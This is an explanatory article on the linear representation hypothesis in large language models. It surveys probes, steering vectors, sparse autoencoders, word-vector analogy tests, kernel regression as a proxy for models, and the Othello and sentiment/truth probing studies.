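# Whether large language models represent concepts linearly, and whether linear models can stand in for them

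## Activations, directions and kernel regression

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives every possible next word a probability. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers whose meaning no engineer chose. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept such as truth or positive sentiment corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of these lists, so that a weighted sum of the numbers is enough to read the concept and adding a vector is enough to change it. Much of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, relies on this idea. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

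Some theorists go further and study linear regression on suitably rich inputs as a stand-in for the language model itself. The claim that regression can stand in for the model differs from the claim that the model represents concepts linearly, and it needs different evidence. The two are easy to confuse because both use the word "linear".

### From text to next-word probabilities

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each. A vector here is just a list of numbers, several thousand of them in a typical model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every position in the text, each layer adds two updates to the vector: one from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In symbols,

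h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update.

Each layer adds to the vector rather than overwriting it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the value of that sum at a given layer for a given piece of text.

After the last layer the model rescales the vector to a standard size and compares it with a stored vector u for each token in its vocabulary. The comparison is an inner product, h·u: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. This gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

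P(token | text) = exp(h·u) / (sum of exp(h·u′) over all tokens u′), or softmax(h·u) for short.

With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Dividing the probability of any token a by that of any token b cancels the total, so the logarithm of the ratio is h·(u_a − u_b), which is exactly linear in the final activation h. Adding a vector v to h therefore shifts this log-ratio by v·(u_a − u_b), whatever the text was. This follows from the architecture alone. Lee and colleagues point out that theoretical results based on the softmax formula cover only the final layer, because whatever an earlier layer holds must still pass through further non-linear processing.

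Earlier layers do hold much of the prediction in a form that a simple readout can recover. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, studied eight open models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. For each layer they fitted an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that converts the layer's activation into something the final readout can use. Without this map, the final readout recovered almost nothing until the last stretch of layers. With it, in two of the largest models, the token that the model would eventually favour already ranked first at layer 1 in about 20% of positions, out of a vocabulary of roughly 100,000. Some of that 20% may come from the map itself, since a trained map can learn which tokens commonly follow the current one. Still, the share rose to 35% over roughly the first fifth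 of the layers. The middle three-fifths mostly narrowed down the candidates, and the last fifth converted the top candidate into the form that the unembedding (the table of vectors u) can read.

### Directions and the tools that rely on them

A direction is a fixed vector v in activation space. The dot product h·v measures how far an activation h lies along v, and a concept "has a direction" if h·v rises and falls with the concept across many different texts.

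To look for a direction that represents a concept, researchers usually train a linear probe. They collect texts with known labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, record the activations h at one layer, and fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. They then test the probe on new labelled texts. If it predicts those labels well, the activations contain the information and a weighted sum can extract it, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information.

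Steering uses a direction to change the model's output. While the model is processing a text, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + cv, where c sets the strength, and runs the remaining layers on the result. If v is a direction for sentiment, the continuation should become more cheerful or more gloomy.

The vector that reads a concept from an activation can differ from the vector that writes it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show why in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, using the concepts "cat" and "happy". To illustrate with numbers, suppose an activation has two entries, each unit of "cat" in the text contributes (1, 0), and each unit of "happy" contributes (1, 1). A text with 2 units of cat and 3 of happy then has the activation (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) reads cat as 5 − 3 = 2, and the probe (0, 1) reads happy as 3. Both readings are exact, although the contributions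 overlap. But steering with the cat probe, by adding (1, −1) to the activation, raises the cat reading by 2 and lowers the happy reading by 1. Adding (1, 0) instead raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged.

Two dimensions can hold two concepts without cross-talk. If a third is added, with the three concepts represented by vectors of length 1 spread at 120 degrees, every pair has an inner product of −1/2. If each vector serves as its own probe, a concept at full strength then produces a reading of −1/2 on the other two. With thousands of dimensions, extra concepts cause much less cross-talk, because very many vectors can be nearly at right angles to one another. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. It depends on each text involving only a few of the concepts, because the small errors add up.

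A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network for finding such directions without labels. It learns a long list of vectors, usually many more than the activation has entries, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of them, under a penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Researchers then look at the texts on which a given weight is large and try to name what it represents. Lee and colleagues recount the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's 2024 model. When researchers increased the feature's weight, the model's output shifted towards the bridge. This steering result is better evidence that the model represents concepts as directions than the autoencoder's output alone, because a sparse autoencoder can rebuild an activation only as a sum of vectors and so will return directions whether or not the model is organised that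 way.

### Word vectors and their analogies

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) traces the geometric idea to the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who proposed in 1973 that people solve analogies by completing a parallelogram in a mental space. To finish "A is to B as C is to …", a person would take the step from A to B and apply it to C.

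Forty years later, the same step appeared in word vectors, which a program learns from which words occur near each other in large bodies of text. Tomas Mikolov and his co-workers found that the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is closest to the vector for "queen". *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013) then introduced a broad test set of 19,544 such questions, covering topics from capitals and currencies to plurals and verb forms. It is now usually called the Google analogy test. GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, scored 75% on it. The offset from "man" to "woman" looked like a direction for gender, so it was natural to suppose that other concepts had directions too.

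The score did not survive a change of questions. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a larger and more balanced set, BATS, with 99,200 questions spread evenly over 40 relations. They trained their own GloVe vectors, which scored 80.4% on the Google test and 28.5% on BATS. Since the vectors were the same in both cases, poor training cannot explain the gap. The Google test was easy in a particular way: two overlapping categories about countries and their capitals made up nearly 57% of its semantic questions, and capitals happen to be one of the relations that offsets capture well. A second set of vectors that Gladkova and colleagues built, directly from word counts, shows how uneven the picture is:

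| Relation in BATS | Example | Accuracy, count-based vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | Athens : Greece | 77% |
| Regular plural | student : students | 71% |
| Binary antonym | up : down | 33% |
| Male and female | actor : actress | 25% |
| Animal and its young | cat : kitten | 2% |
| Animal and shelter | fox : den | 0% |

The male–female relation, the one behind the famous example, succeeds a quarter of the time.

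Even the successes are partly an artefact of the scoring. The usual method excludes the three question words from the possible answers. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, removed this exclusion, the nearest word to the computed point was the third question word in 93% of cases. With the exclusion, the method scored 60% on one set of vectors, but returning the third word's nearest neighbour, without using the first two words, still scored about 24%. Plurals are especially easy to find this way because a word like "bananas" lies so close to "banana" that almost any small step will reach it. For plurals, the nearest-neighbour rule scored 70%, and moving in the *opposite* direction from the offset scored 45%.

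Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, agree that the standard analogy test is flawed but find that several popular sets of word vectors still encode linguistic regularities. They replaced the test with two measures. The first tests whether the offsets between two classes of words, such as countries and cities, point in roughly the same direction even for mismatched pairs like France and London. The second tests whether correct pairs show a regularity beyond that.

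*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a plausible explanation of why word analogies form parallelograms. It models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes (royal or not, feminine or not) and assumes that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the rest. Independent effects on probability multiply, so taking logarithms, as GloVe does with its word counts, turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors that reproduce this sum must be linear in the attributes, up to a constant, so switching one attribute moves every word by the same amount and the parallelogram closes exactly. In the paper's simulations, the effect persists when noise is added and when most of the vocabulary is removed. The theory also suggests that analogies should fail when the two pairs do not differ by the same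 single attribute, as with a fox and its den and a bee and its hive, though the paper does not apply the theory to BATS.

Results for current language models are mixed and depend heavily on which vectors are used. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) reran BATS by feeding models single words and taking the final activation. GloVe scored 34.8%, Meta's Llama 2 14.5% and Llama 3 only 5.0%, while OpenAI's ada-002, a model built to produce vectors for comparing texts, scored 41.2%. A word without context is an unusual input for a model whose final activation is used to predict the next token, so the low Llama scores are weak evidence against directions in general, but they do show that the word-vector result does not simply carry over to language models.

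Analogies work better in cleaner settings. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tests networks trained on short sequences of symbols, using analogies such as ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩, and finds that the right sequence ranks first 99.2% of the time. It suggests that the network assigns a vector to each pairing of a symbol with a position and adds these vectors up, so the unwanted terms in the analogy cancel.

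### Linear regression on richer inputs

The second claim concerns linear regression, a statistical tool that predicts a target y from inputs x by a weighted sum, w·x. It chooses the weights that minimise the total squared error on the training data. When there are many inputs and few data points, fitting noise in the data can make the weights large. Ridge regression discourages this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to the error. A larger λ gives smaller weights and a looser fit to the training data.

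No straight line passes through three data points with inputs −1, 0 and 1 and targets 1, 0 and 1. The least-squares line is flat at a height of 2/3 and misses all three. If the regression is given x² as a second input, it fits the data exactly, with a weight of 0 on x and 1 on x². The function that turns x into the pair (x, x²) is called a feature map, written φ(x). The model is still linear in the features, because its prediction is a weighted sum of them, but the feature map lets that prediction curve as x changes.

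There is a second way to do the same calculation. Define the kernel as the inner product of two feature lists,

k(x, x′) = φ(x)·φ(x′) = xx′ + x²x′²,

which serves as a measure of similarity between two inputs. The prediction can then take the form of a weighted sum over the *data points*:

f(x) = α₁k(−1, x) + α₂k(0, x) + α₃k(1, x).

To find the weights, work out the kernel on the training inputs. The point −1 has a similarity of 1 + 1 = 2 with itself and of −1 + 1 = 0 with the point 1. The point 1 likewise has a similarity of 2 with itself, and the point 0 has a similarity of 0 with everything. Matching the three targets therefore requires 2α₁ = 1, 0·α₂ = 0 and 2α₃ = 1. So α₁ and α₃ are 1/2. The data leave α₂ open, and it makes no difference to the prediction, but any ridge penalty, however small, sets it to 0. With weights 1/2, 0, 1/2 the prediction is

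f(x) = ½(−x + x²) + ½(x + x²) = x²,

the same answer as before. A penalty of λ shrinks it to 2x²/(2 + λ), so that λ = ½ gives 0.8x² and the fit at the two ends drops from 1 to 0.8.

Kernel regression needs only the similarities between data points, never the features themselves. It has one weight α per data point, even if the feature map has millions of entries, or infinitely many. This is no advantage with only three points and two features. Theorists like kernel regression because it can handle such large feature maps, and because they can often work out in advance how well it will generalise. The tangent kernel takes its feature map from a neural network, and much of the argument that we can learn about networks by studying regression depends on it.

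A regression that fits its training data perfectly can still be wrong on other inputs. The three points above also lie on the graph of |x|. If |x| produced them, the correct value at x = 2 is 2, but the regression predicts 4. With a rich enough feature map, a regression can fit any finite set of points with distinct inputs exactly, so the more informative test is how well it predicts points outside the training data.

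### Two separate claims

*Claim A* is that concepts are linear in the activations, meaning that a fixed direction at some layer of the trained model is enough to read or change a concept. Some versions of this claim are much stronger than others. The evidence comes from inside the model, mainly from probes and steering.

*Claim B* is that a linear model on a rich feature map is a fair proxy for the language model, so that results derived for the linear model also hold for the language model. Testing this requires comparing the two as predictors, to see whether they give similar answers on new inputs, improve at a similar rate with more data, and respond similarly to changes in training.

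Claim A can hold where claim B fails. Suppose a small network takes the number x as input and, while training on the three points, develops an internal unit that computes x². A probe on that unit then recovers the target perfectly. But a theorist who had modelled the network before training, using its initial feature x alone, would have concluded that it could never fit the data. The activations became linear in x² because training changed the feature map, and a regression with a fixed feature map leaves that change out. Similarly, the softmax readout makes the log-odds between tokens linear in the last activation, however complicated the mapping from text to that activation is.

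A linear rule can also describe a model's behaviour without describing its internal activations. Liu and colleagues gave six language models 846 analogy problems and compared their answers with the parallelogram rule's predictions in GloVe's word vectors, which are separate from the models' own activations. The rule ranked 86% of the answers in the top 0.1% of a vocabulary of 2.2 million words. But that top 0.1% contains about 2,200 words, and ranking words only by their similarity to the analogy's third word did slightly better, at 89%. Liu and colleagues also looked for the parallelogram inside four of the models and found little sign of it. How closely an analogy matched a parallelogram predicted people's ratings of it with a standardised coefficient of 0.193 in GloVe, compared with 0.033 to 0.094 in the models' activations for isolated words.

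## What it means to represent a concept linearly

"The model represents this concept linearly" can mean several things, so researchers can agree on every experiment and still disagree about claim A. The claim may be about all concepts or only some, and about how the model stores a concept or how a probe reads it. A result for one layer of one model is also often quoted as if it held for language models in general.

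### All features or only some

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong and a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, a distinction they credit to Smith (2024). In the strong version, every feature a network uses is a direction, while in the weak version, some are. One counterexample is enough to refute the strong version, and researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

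The weak version is very hard to refute. One success makes it true, and later failures don't count against it, because its defender can always reply that the failed feature wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues find that most papers citing the hypothesis rely on this version, which gives them little support. The fact that one feature is a direction doesn't mean another is, even when the two share a name. For example, "gender" has meant the step from "king" to "queen" in one study and bias in sentences about nurses in another. A result for one model also doesn't automatically hold for its successor, which has different training data and activations. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers test a hypothesis about it.

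### Three senses of "linear"

Neither version specifies what it means for a feature to be a direction. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three senses. In the subspace sense, the offsets between paired words, such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man", lie along one line. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can detect the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others.

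Park and colleagues define a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of output words that differ only in that concept. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently, so that every combination exists. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian cannot vary independently, so they are not separable.

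The subspace sense leads to the measurement sense in one step. Suppose that u_queen − u_king is a positive multiple α of a fixed vector g. By the softmax formula, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are

h·(u_queen − u_king) = α(h·g),

so g works as a probe for gender on the final activation h. Other pairs have their own α but share the direction g. A trained probe can also pick up side information. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French might learn to look for men as well, whereas g would not.

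If the two word pairs shared a direction exactly, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" would have to be a fixed multiple of the log-odds of "woman" over "man" in every context, even in a sentence about playing cards that gives no reason to prefer "woman". Real models can meet this strict condition only approximately.

A steering vector s must instead have a positive inner product with g and an inner product of zero with the corresponding vector of every separable concept. Suppose the vector g is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for French. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises both log-odds, making the output both more female and more French. Adding (1, −1) raises the gender log-odds by 1 and leaves the French log-odds unchanged. This swaps the roles of reading and writing in the earlier example of "cat" and "happy", since the vectors that read the concepts now overlap and the steering vectors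 have to correct for it.

### The causal inner product

To compute the steering vector from g, Park and colleagues look for a symmetric matrix M such that g·Mg′ = 0 for every pair of separable concepts. They call ⟨g, g′⟩ = g·Mg′ a causal inner product. The vector s = Mg then has the properties a steering vector needs. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2) turns (1, 0) into the gender steering vector (1, −1), and (1, 1) into the French steering vector (0, 1).

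The ordinary inner product has no special status here, because training does not determine the angles between token vectors. If we multiply every token vector by an invertible matrix A and every final activation by the inverse transpose of A, the logits and training loss stay the same, but the angles can change. For example, one such matrix takes (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, to (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles.

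To estimate M for a real model, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that the word is French is little help in predicting whether it refers to a man. Under that assumption, the inverse of the token vectors' covariance matrix is a valid choice of M. Using it whitens the token vectors, meaning it rescales them so that they spread equally in all directions. The assumption leaves one number per dimension free, so other choices of M also fit, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing among them.

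They tested this on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, most of them relations from BATS. For each word pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs and measured how closely the left-out pair's offset matched that direction, using 100,000 random word pairs for comparison. The left-out offsets were clearly better aligned than the random ones for every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". The samples were small, between 4 and 63 pairs per concept, partly because the method needs words that are single tokens, which excludes words like "princess" that LLaMA-2 splits into two.

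The male–female relation passed this test, although it succeeded only a quarter of the time in the BATS analogies described earlier. Both results can hold because an offset can point in roughly the right direction without producing the right word.

Park and colleagues also found evidence for the other two senses. The French-to-Spanish direction, built from word pairs, separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. To test steering, they used 15 contexts such as "Long live the", where the model predicts "king". Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged. At the greatest strength, "queen" became the top prediction for "Long live the" and "king" dropped out of the top five. The softmax formula guarantees that the log-odds change linearly with the strength of the added vector,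 so the informative result is that the gender vector barely affected capitalisation.

The method applies only to some concepts. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no counterfactual word pairs, and that a single pair can fit several concepts at once. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tests it on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3.

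### Random concepts are nearly perpendicular too

In LLaMA-2, most pairs of the 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, as the theory predicts for separable concepts. Golechha and Nandi objected that almost any set of concepts would be. In *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense* (2024), they reran the code from the later paper on animals and other hierarchies, first with words for emotions and then with made-up categories that grouped "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". The made-up categories produced much the same right angles as the animals. Words for joy also looked perpendicular to sadness, although Golechha and Nandi expected opposites to point in opposite directions.

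A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), explains why. The inner product of two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. The Gemma model in these experiments has 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.02. Whitening pushes the token vectors closer to right angles, and if a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make them all exactly perpendicular. Any invented set of categories would then satisfy the theory. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but the same patterns appeared when Golechha and colleagues replaced the trained token vectors with random ones.

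A co-author of the criticised paper replied in a comment on the first post that the joy and sadness plot had been made without estimating a direction for joy. When one was estimated, its cosine with the sadness direction was 0.22, about ten times the chance level. But the cosine was positive, so steering towards sadness would also make words for joy slightly more likely, perhaps because both directions favour emotional words in general.

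The author also conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and reported new ones. In one, the right angle between "animal" and the step from "animal" to "mammal" disappeared when a random concept replaced "animal". Lee and colleagues consider this nearly trivial, because if v_mammal and v_random are almost perpendicular, then (v_mammal − v_random)·v_random is close to −|v_random|², which cannot be zero. A second baseline is more convincing. Mammals are animals, so the estimates for the two concepts share words, and that overlap alone produces right angles even when the token vectors are shuffled. Splitting the words so that the estimates no longer overlapped removed the right angles between the shuffled vectors but not between the real ones.

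This answers the objection for hierarchies. The near-zero inner products between separable concepts in the 2023 paper are still little evidence, since chance would also produce small values in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions. But the agreement among left-out pairs on a shared direction is harder to explain by chance than it would be in a small space, because two unrelated offsets rarely point the same way in so many dimensions.

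### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently. A layer *stores* m features linearly if its activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.

The features are linearly *readable* if each also has a fixed probe b_i for which b_i·h is within some error ε of z_i. Storage does not imply readability. When m is larger than the number of neurons d, many combinations of strengths give the same activation, but if at most k features are active at once, a search can still find the right one, by choosing the combination whose strengths have the smallest total size. Classical results in compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies this problem, show that a number of neurons proportional to k log(m/k) is then enough. But a search of this kind is not a weighted sum, and linear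 probes need more room:

- A number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough for linear probes to read every feature.
- At least a number proportional to (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary.

Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed for the search and roughly quadruples the number needed for linear probes. The total number of features matters much less, because the number of neurons needed grows only logarithmically with it.

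The first bound comes from giving each feature a random vector that also serves as its probe. If every two different vectors have an inner product smaller than ε/k, then k active features can together disturb a reading by less than ε. From the proof by Garg and colleagues, random vectors meet this condition with at least even odds when

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln 2).

For a million features with five active at a time, and an error below 0.5, which is just enough to tell a feature at full strength from an absent one, the formula gives about 5,700 neurons, not far above LLaMA-2's 4,096. With ten active features, it gives about 22,700. With five active features out of a billion, it gives only about 8,400. These numbers of neurons are enough even for the worst possible combination of features, and a better arrangement might need fewer.

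The second bound shows that the k² growth is unavoidable, up to a factor of log k. In an m-by-m table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature, the diagonal entries must be near 1. Because every activation has only d entries, the table has rank at most d, and a low-rank table with such a diagonal cannot have tiny entries everywhere else. Garg and colleagues prove that if d is too small, some probe picks up interference from k features at once, all with the same sign, and the total exceeds ε. Adding a bias and a non-linear activation function to the probe does not help much.

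Features can be readable without being perpendicular, as "cat" and "happy" showed. In an extreme example, Garg and colleagues add one long vector to all the storage vectors and another, nearly perpendicular to it, to all the probes. By their formulas, the readings can remain accurate even when any two storage vectors have a cosine of about 0.9 and each feature's storage vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe. Accuracy depends on each probe being nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' storage vectors. If every vector has length 1 and the error is small, each feature again has one direction, at right angles to the others.

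### One model, one layer, one feature, one dataset

Lee and colleagues conclude that "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" is not a well-defined question. They propose to ask it only about a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, with the feature specified precisely enough to score a prediction of it. Their definition has two parts:

- *Formation*: some matrix W and constant b exist for which Wh + b predicts the feature, with an average loss over the dataset no greater than a tolerance fixed in advance.
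- *Use*: given such a representation, a specified intervention on the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output.

Someone could then claim, for example, that a probe at layer 15 of a given model identifies the sentiment of film reviews from a given collection with an error rate of at most 5%. If that claim turns out to be false, redefining "some features" can't make it true.

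How well a linear probe works can depend on exactly how the feature is defined. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for black and white pieces were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Results also depend on the layer. Park and colleagues' theorems cover only the final layer, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem, citing a study of a 28-layer model in which probes and steering worked best at layer 15.

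The new definition replaces one general hypothesis with many separate claims, each about a particular combination of model, layer and feature. It does not explain why some combinations pass while others fail.

### Why a probe is not a steering vector

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probes and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, although researchers often treat them as interchangeable because both are lists of d numbers when they are for the same layer. A steering vector is a displacement in activation space, while a probe is a function that takes an activation and returns a number. A change of coordinates can therefore alter the two lists differently.

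Suppose we stretch the first coordinate of every activation by a factor of 10. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (10, 1) to have the same effect as before, and a probe (1, 1) must become (0.1, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine between the two vectors falls from 1 to about 0.2, though neither the concept nor the information in the activations has changed. In general, if activations change from h to Ah, steering vectors change from v to Av and probes change from w to the inverse transpose of A times w.

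Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for converting probes into steering vectors that respects every invertible change of coordinates is the useless one that sends every probe to zero. Choosing an inner product gives a conversion, but it respects only rotations and reflections, plus uniform rescaling if only the direction matters. Park and colleagues choose their inner product explicitly. Many other studies choose one without saying so, for instance when they compute the cosine between probe weights and steering vectors. Yao and colleagues see the dispute with Golechha as a disagreement over which inner product the claim of perpendicularity relies on.

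Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its angles are facts about it, but they reply that such facts belong to that training run until someone shows that they recur in others. How serious the problem is depends on where in the model one looks. An attention head compares "query" vectors with "key" vectors by inner products. In the standard design, multiplying the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves the model's output exactly the same, so one can learn nothing about what the model computes from the angle between two keys. That change does not affect the residual stream, where most probing and steering takes place, so it is no reason to distrust angles measured there.

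### Linear properties that hold in all models or none

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) concludes that when two models give identical next-token probabilities, some linear properties carry over from one to the other and others need not. The paper separates the part of the final activations and token vectors that affects the probabilities from any part that doesn't. Two models with the same vocabulary give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts that affect them, even if one model has more dimensions than the other. The remaining parts can differ in any way.

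Suppose we append the question "Is the text written in English?" to a passage. The model represents the question linearly if, as far as the answers "yes" and "no" are concerned, its final activation after the question is a fixed matrix times its final activation before the question, plus a constant. A linear probe on the earlier activation can then recover the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no". Marconato and colleagues' main result is a proof that if this property depends only on the effective parts, then either every model with the same next-token probabilities has it or none does, whatever their weights.

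Suppose two models make identical predictions, and in one of them the offset from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the offset from "lucky" to "luckiest". In the other model, these offsets must be parallel within the effective part, but the full offsets may point in different directions. Right angles may not be preserved even in the effective part, because invertible linear maps can change angles. Published plots of whole vectors often show parallel offsets, though the theorem does not imply that they should. To explain this, Marconato and colleagues suggest that the models may have no ineffective part, or that training may be more likely to produce some of the equivalent models than others.

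The theorem applies only to models whose probabilities match exactly, and those of separately trained models match at best approximately. It also does not explain why a given property would hold in all the equivalent models rather than in none of them.

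## The case that most concepts are directions

The linear representation hypothesis is easier to defend as the claim that models usually represent concepts as directions than as the claim that they always do. On this view, a researcher whose linear probe fails should first suspect their definition of the concept. The evidence comes from probes, steering, and theories about why training would favour directions.

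### The Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, with no board, rules or colours. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

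Li and colleagues tested whether the activations held the state of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which were small two-layer networks, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. This suggested that the model represented the board non-linearly.

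Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, went back to the same model and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the current player. Their results, with layers counted from 0, were:

| Probe | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
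| Non-linear, black/white/empty | 63.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99% | 99.6% |

The choice of concept decided the result because a disc's colour depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let s be +1 if the disc belongs to the current player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when s × t = 1 and white otherwise. If the activation holds s and t along separate directions, a linear probe for colour computes w₁s + w₂t + b. Its readings for the two kinds of black disc, (s, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to 2b, and so do its readings for the two kinds of white disc, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can therefore give positive readings for all black discs and negative readings for all white ones, because 2b would have to be both positive and negative. A non-linear probe succeeded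 because it can multiply s by t.

This would also explain the score of about 75%. About 53% of the squares in these games are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time. The relative labels also fit the task better, since the rules are the same for both players and whether a move is legal depends only on whose discs are where.

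Nanda and colleagues then used the probe vectors to steer the model. In 1,000 test positions, they added a vector at every layer to change one disc from "yours" to "mine" or the reverse, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10 with it. Li and colleagues' more elaborate method, which adjusts the activations step by step using a non-linear probe, averaged 0.12 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a second Othello study from 2023, found almost the same probe accuracies for "mine" and "yours" as Nanda and colleagues did, rising from 90.8% to 99.5% through the layers.

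A sceptic can reply that some version of any concept will turn out linear if researchers have enough freedom to redefine it. Nanda and colleagues raise this problem themselves, with the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the squared distance between two objects. This could be called a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. In the Othello case, though, the new labels were simple, and adding the corresponding vectors changed the moves as the rules require. The hypothesis had also made the risky prediction that some linear code existed where earlier probes had found none. However, the board directions do not explain everything the model does. Late in the game, it often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board.

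### Sentiment, truth, space and time

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models trained on ordinary text. They wrote template film reviews with positive or negative adjectives and applied five methods to the activations at those adjectives, including a logistic regression probe, the difference between the average positive and average negative activations, and a clustering method that used no labels. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99. Their cosine similarity with a random direction was at most 0.024.

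To test whether the model used the direction, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activation along it. The most effective of the five directions, which they had trained for this purpose, reversed the answer for all of the template reviews and 53.5% of real film-review phrases. The difference of averages reversed 82% and 17%, respectively. When they removed the sentiment direction from the activations, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying real phrases, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas alone. Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model must be collecting the sentiment of the preceding words there. The model clearly relies heavily on one direction, but swapping it at a single layer leaves the answer unchanged for nearly half of the real phrases.

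*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) did the same for truth in LLaMA-2, using simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. In the 13- and 70-billion-weight models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish translations. The probes were not simply detecting likely text. In negated statements, such as a statement that a Spanish word does not have some unrelated meaning, truth and probability are negatively correlated (−0.89 for the negated translations). Probes trained to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets of this kind.

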